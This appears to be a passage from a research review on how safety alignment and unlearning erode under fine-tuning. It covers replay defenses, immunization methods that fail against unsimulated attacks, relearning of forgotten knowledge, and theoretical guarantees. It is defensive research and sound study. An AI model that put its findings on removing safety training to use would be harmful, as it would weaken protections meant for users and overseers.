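Some harmless examples damage safety more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 everyday instructions. The attack success rate rose from 3.2% to 15.1% when they chose the examples with the largest gradients, to 9.8% with random examples and to 4.9% with examples near the median gradient size. Large gradients tended to come from tasks with very short answers, which differ sharply from a chat model's usual style.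 Guo and colleagues had found that the examples that conflicted most with safety did no more damage than others. The two results can both be right, because Guo's team sorted examples by the direction of their gradients and Bach's team sorted them by size.

Replaying safety data works better than choosing examples carefully, at least in chat models. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) used Dark Experience Replay (DER), which stores a set of harmful requests and the safe model's predictions for them. During fine-tuning, the model also trains to reproduce those predictions, much as it does in SafeGrad. After training on GSM8K math problems, Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 0.5% with DER and 66.0% without it. Its math accuracy was 22.0% with DER and 24.8% without.

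The side effects of replay depend on what the model learns from the stored requests. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) compared training on written example answers, mostly refusals, with matching the original model's predictions. Training Mistral-7B on the written answers left its attack success rate 51 percentage points below the original model's but raised wrongful refusals on a hard test by 53 points. Matching predictions changed each by only about 5 points. Matching is therefore the better choice if the original model was already safe, but it also preserves any flaws the original had.

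### The later fine-tuner resembles the simulated one

Immunization methods such as IMMA and CLAMP, like TAR and Booster, simulate harmful fine-tuning in advance and assume that real attacks will resemble the simulation. Changing the fine-tuning weakened immunization in image generators, image classifiers and language models. TamperBench searched broadly over training settings and found a similar weakness in hardened chat models.

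Simulating more kinds of fine-tuning might help, but the most reliable fix is for the company that hosts a model to control the fine-tuning itself. Developers who release the weights can't do this, so they have to guess which kinds of fine-tuning to simulate.

### The unwanted behavior sits in one part of the model

Antidote prunes selected weights, SalUn edits selected weights, and Safe LoRA and LSSF look for directions in the weights that matter for safety. *SIMU* (2025) lists other unlearning methods of this kind in language and vision. It notes that researchers tested most of them on older language models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and have largely not explored how well they work on models that write text one token at a time.

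The assumption holds less well for models that combine several parts. In the vision-language experiments by Balaji and colleagues, unlearning only in the image encoder or the connecting layer did not protect against typed requests. VLA-Forget edits three parts of a robot's model for a similar reason, although most of its benefit came from editing the language model.

The assumption is also doubtful in chat models. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the main directions in which different kinds of training move the weights. Helpful and harmful training shared many of these directions, and the study found no separate set for safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado studied internal activations instead, removing the direction associated with refusal from Llama models that had been trained on written refusals. The models mostly kept refusing. Preserving that direction may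 therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping a model safe.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites contrary evidence from an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% did little. Both findings can be true if safety depends on weights that other abilities also use. In that case, a developer could find those weights but be unable to change them without side effects.

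Finding the right weights may not explain why an unlearning method works. *LACUNA* (2026) cites earlier research in which success didn't depend on editing the weights that a search had identified. LACUNA offers a better test because it sets, before training, where a model will store certain knowledge, so researchers know the correct location. Until a method passes such a test, it should at least work better than editing an equal number of randomly chosen weights.

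### Training examples can be removed independently

SISA and basic influence functions work best when training examples have little to do with each other. Recommenders break this assumption because they learn from the links between users. RecEraser partly addresses this problem by grouping similar users, and SCIF by using substitute ratings.

Facts in a language model are linked too. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) calls this knowledge entanglement and cites studies in which prompts reactivated knowledge related to what a model had supposedly forgotten. If unlearning suppresses an answer but leaves its links to related facts intact, questions about those facts may bring it back. In the language experiments by Xiang and colleagues, unlearning a fact in English partly erased it in Turkish but barely affected it in Chinese, which suggests something similar.

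Whether such links are a problem depends on the goal. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that to remove a behavior, forgetting must spread beyond the examples in the forget set, just as learning spreads beyond the training examples. When the goal is to remove specific data, that spread is an error. The two goals coincide only when the forget set contains every training example of the behavior. A developer can't make examples independent, but can test related questions to check that harmful answers are gone and harmless ones remain.

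### Deletion comes as one large request

Lubitzsch and colleagues point out that the competition on face photos deleted 2% of the training data in a single request. When they instead sent recommenders many small deletion requests, the general methods often deteriorated, especially in models that process a user's history as a sequence. Image generators can have the same problem. In one face generator, later deletions brought back photos that it had already forgotten.

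The evidence from chat models is indirect because it concerns repeated fine-tuning, not repeated deletion. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two chat models on coding, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. Without a defense, both models had a higher attack success rate after training than before, and much of the variation in that rate was associated with which task came last. A defense tested on only one update may therefore not work after three.

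Batching deletion requests helped SCIF, but someone who wants sensitive data removed may not be able to wait. For image generators, LASTING reduced the share of deleted photos that reappeared. Lubitzsch and colleagues suggest running several copies of a low-compute unlearning method with different random seeds and combining them, but they haven't tested this.

### A retrained model is the right standard

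Most methods for data removal aim to match a model retrained without the deleted data. A recommender can meet this standard without giving people what they want, since even a retrained system may keep recommending wine to someone who deleted every wine purchase. Likewise, the tiger classifier still recognized most tiger sketches when retrained without them. For a chat model, the standard is also impractical because retraining usually costs too much for anyone to make the comparison.

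The standard may have a theoretical problem too. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied "local" unlearning, which uses only gradients from the forget set. Suppose two models train on the same datasets in different orders and then go through the same unlearning procedure. For a simple linear model and unlearning by gradient ascent, they proved that after enough steps t the distance d between the two models' predictions satisfies

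d ≥ C(1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where C and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the step size. The predictions move apart exponentially, so both models can't stay close to the same retrained model.

Training order also mattered in experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The researchers trained each model on four datasets in turn, one of which taught it to refuse harmful requests, and then made it unlearn the refusals. When they used gradient ascent for the unlearning on an eight-billion-weight Llama model, the log-probability of refusing fell by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first and by only 2.9 if it had learned them last.

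Comparisons with retraining can still be meaningful. A developer who knows the original order could retrain in that order, which would give each model its own standard. The proof also excludes methods that use the retain set, as RMU and NPO usually do. But it supports Lubitzsch and colleagues' caution that, although closeness to a retrained model suggests success, distance from one is weak evidence of failure, because two equally valid retrained models can differ from each other.

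*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports that unlearned models can pass the usual tests even though their internal features differ from a retrained model's. The larger this mismatch, the more easily the forgotten behavior returned. In models edited with SalUn, restoring the missing features and removing the extra ones reduced relearning. Removing the same extra features but adding random ones in place of the missing ones reduced it less, so restoring the right features seems to matter.

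The best fix is to choose a standard that fits the goal. Retraining is a suitable standard for removing data, when feasible. For removing a behavior, the standard should be a direct count of how often the behavior occurs, repeated after further training.

### Behavior changes only when weights change

A company that runs its safety tests only after a model update assumes that safety doesn't change between updates. Zhao and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for agents with memory, even when the model's weights never change. An agent can also become unsafe abruptly. In one experiment by Shao and colleagues, an agent behaved safely until round 60 and then began behaving unsafely. They concluded that a particular incident in memory can set off the failure, whereas self-training wore safety down gradually.

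In chat models, text in the prompt can have a similar effect. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that a user can reteach a model removed knowledge by supplying it in the prompt, even after exact unlearning. However, in one test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), five examples from the forget set didn't restore the lost knowledge in the model Yi-6B. Its score had fallen from 78.9 to zero after unlearning by gradient ascent, which often wrecks a model, so it may have been too damaged to use the examples.

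It isn't always desirable to stop a model from using information it has unlearned. A company might make a support model unlearn a customer's old letters but still need it to read her next one. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) studies whether unlearned models can still use forgotten knowledge when a user provides it. A more practical fix than blocking that use is to test agents with their current memories loaded, and to repeat the test as the memories grow.

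### Two guarantees and their conditions

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two common ways to protect a model during fine-tuning. Its theory shows what must be true for harmless training data or a small change in the weights to count as safe.

**Training on safety data.** The provider minimizes

task loss + λ · loss on proxy safety data

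where λ sets how much safety counts. The safety data are a "proxy" because a provider often doesn't have the data from the original safety training. Let D_s be the original safety requests and μ_s the correct answers to them, and let D̂ and μ̂ be the proxy's requests and answers. The safety gap G_s is how far the model's loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible loss. Chen and colleagues proved that G_s is at most a constant times

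1/λ + ‖D̂ − D_s‖ + average of ‖μ̂ − μ_s‖ + average of D_KL(μ_s ‖ μ̂)

The terms after 1/λ measure how much the proxy's requests and answers differ from the originals. If λ is zero, 1/λ is infinite and there is no guarantee, no matter how harmless the customer's data is. A large λ doesn't help much if the proxy is a poor match.

They also limited the cost to the customer's task. If μ_f stands for the task's correct answers, the task loss exceeds its minimum by at most

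λ · sum of D̂(x) · D_KL(μ̂(x) ‖ μ_f(x)), over requests x that occur in both datasets

If λ is 0.5, a tenth of the safety requests also occur in the task data, and the divergence for each is 2, the extra task loss is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. If the datasets share no requests, the extra task loss is zero.

These results assume that training finds the best possible weights and that the model can give all the required answers. The proof also requires a lower limit on the probability the model assigns to any answer, but the paper states an upper limit on log-probabilities, which restricts nothing because they can never exceed zero. Long answers can have extremely low probabilities, so the constant in the guarantee may be very large.

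**Staying near the safe weights.** The provider allows the weights θ to move at most a distance ε from the safe model θ_s. The safety gap is then limited by

G_s(θ) ≤ G_s(θ_s) + Lε

where L is the steepest rate at which the safety loss can change nearby. With ε = 0.05, the gap can grow by at most 0.1 if L is 2, but by as much as 10 if L is 200. A small change in the weights is therefore safe only if the loss is not too steep. Bach and colleagues describe earlier work in which safe models sit in a "safety basin" with sharp edges, where L would be very large.

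Chen and colleagues proved that the gap on the task falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2L′), where g is the gradient of the task loss at the safe weights and L′ is an upper bound on that loss's curvature. This can hold only if ε lets the weights move far enough to produce that drop.

Their experiments with Llama-2-7B agree with the theory but don't test refusals. The researchers used Orca, a general collection of instructions and answers, as the "safety" data and measured how well the model kept Orca's answers. Proxy answers written by GPT-4, which also wrote Orca's, preserved those answers better than proxy answers written by another model. Keeping the weights close to their starting values limited learning more than training on proxy data did.

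Chat models hosted by their original developer come closest to meeting the conditions of the first guarantee, because the developer has the original safety data. For a vision-language model, that data would need to include harmful requests in every form the model accepts, since typed requests are a poor proxy for pictures. Agents and robots would need recorded examples of safe actions. The proof doesn't directly cover diffusion models, which learn to predict noise rather than assign probabilities to a list of answers. It also fits deletion from a recommender poorly, because forgetting a purchase doesn't mean learning one correct answer.

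The second guarantee could apply to almost any neural network that starts out safe, including an image generator after a successful erasure, but nobody knows L for a large model. It doesn't help with a deletion request, because the starting model still contains the data. It also doesn't cover an agent's memory, because memory adds text to the original requests, and when ε is zero the theorem only guarantees that the model's safety on the original requests won't change. Neither guarantee protects a model that anyone can download, since the person fine-tuning it can ignore both limits.

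### One cause or many?

Researchers disagree about whether these failures share a cause. A fix that works in one domain should carry over to others if the failures come from the way all neural networks learn. But if the causes differ by domain, each domain needs its own definitions of safety and forgetting.

Alssum and colleagues make a practical case for a shared cause by treating the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the long-known tendency of networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. Several of the remedies they borrowed date from 2017 to 2020, before today's safety-trained chat models existed. One of them, A-GEM, corrects conflicting gradients with the same formula as SafeGrad. On harmless math data, A-GEM held the attack success rate to 0.9%.

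*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues on theoretical grounds that if the curvature of a new task's loss steers later training steps into the few directions that safety depends on, movement in those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time t early in training. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the minimum damage by 16. Nothing in this argument is specific to language, so it could in principle apply to an image generator.

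The results from image generators also look similar to those from chat models. Yuan and colleagues found that ordinary training pulls an erased model back toward its original weights. Bach and colleagues describe chat models being pulled back toward their pretrained behavior, which they attribute to the far greater amount of pretraining data.

However, problems with the same cause don't always have the same fix. EWC, another borrowed method, penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for safety, but it left the attack success rate at 44.8% after math training. With A-GEM, the rate rose to 16.6% when a tenth of the data was harmful. A third method, Learning without Forgetting, held the rate to 2.7% with the same share of harmful data, but the rate jumped to 55.6% when that share doubled. At that point the model is learning the opposite of its safety training rather than forgetting it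 by accident.

The geometric theory also has gaps. Its measure of overlap with the sensitive directions generally separated dangerous datasets from safer ones when the researchers trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. Kim and colleagues saw image generators lose safety early in training, while the theory predicts a slow start. The theory's warning about defenses that set the sensitive directions only once, at the start of training, applies less to A-GEM and SafeGrad, which recalculate their corrections during training.

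The case for separate explanations rests mainly on goals. Better optimization wouldn't settle the following cases, because an optimizer can preserve only what its loss measures, and someone has to decide what that is. In Plaut's example of the diabetes drug, the safe action was to ask for the dose or look it up, so even a defense that kept every refusal intact would have preserved the wrong thing. The GLM web agent had hardly any refusals to preserve. In a recommender, the same result can count as correct data removal and still fail to protect someone with an addiction.

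Both sides are partly right, because a defense needs both a way to limit an update and a definition of what the update must not change. Methods for limiting updates are more likely to work beyond chat models. Replay, for instance, needs only stored examples and a loss. But someone has to define what to preserve in each domain, just as someone has to supply the safety data before Chen and colleagues' theory can be used.

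Researchers could test this division by training a web agent on harmless tasks while replaying ordinary chat refusals, then repeating the training while replaying recorded examples of safe actions instead. If both versions stayed safe, the result would support the shared account. If only the version trained with safe actions stayed safe, replay would have carried over to agents, but the chat model's definition of safety would not have. If neither stayed safe, agents would probably need a different method as well as different examples.
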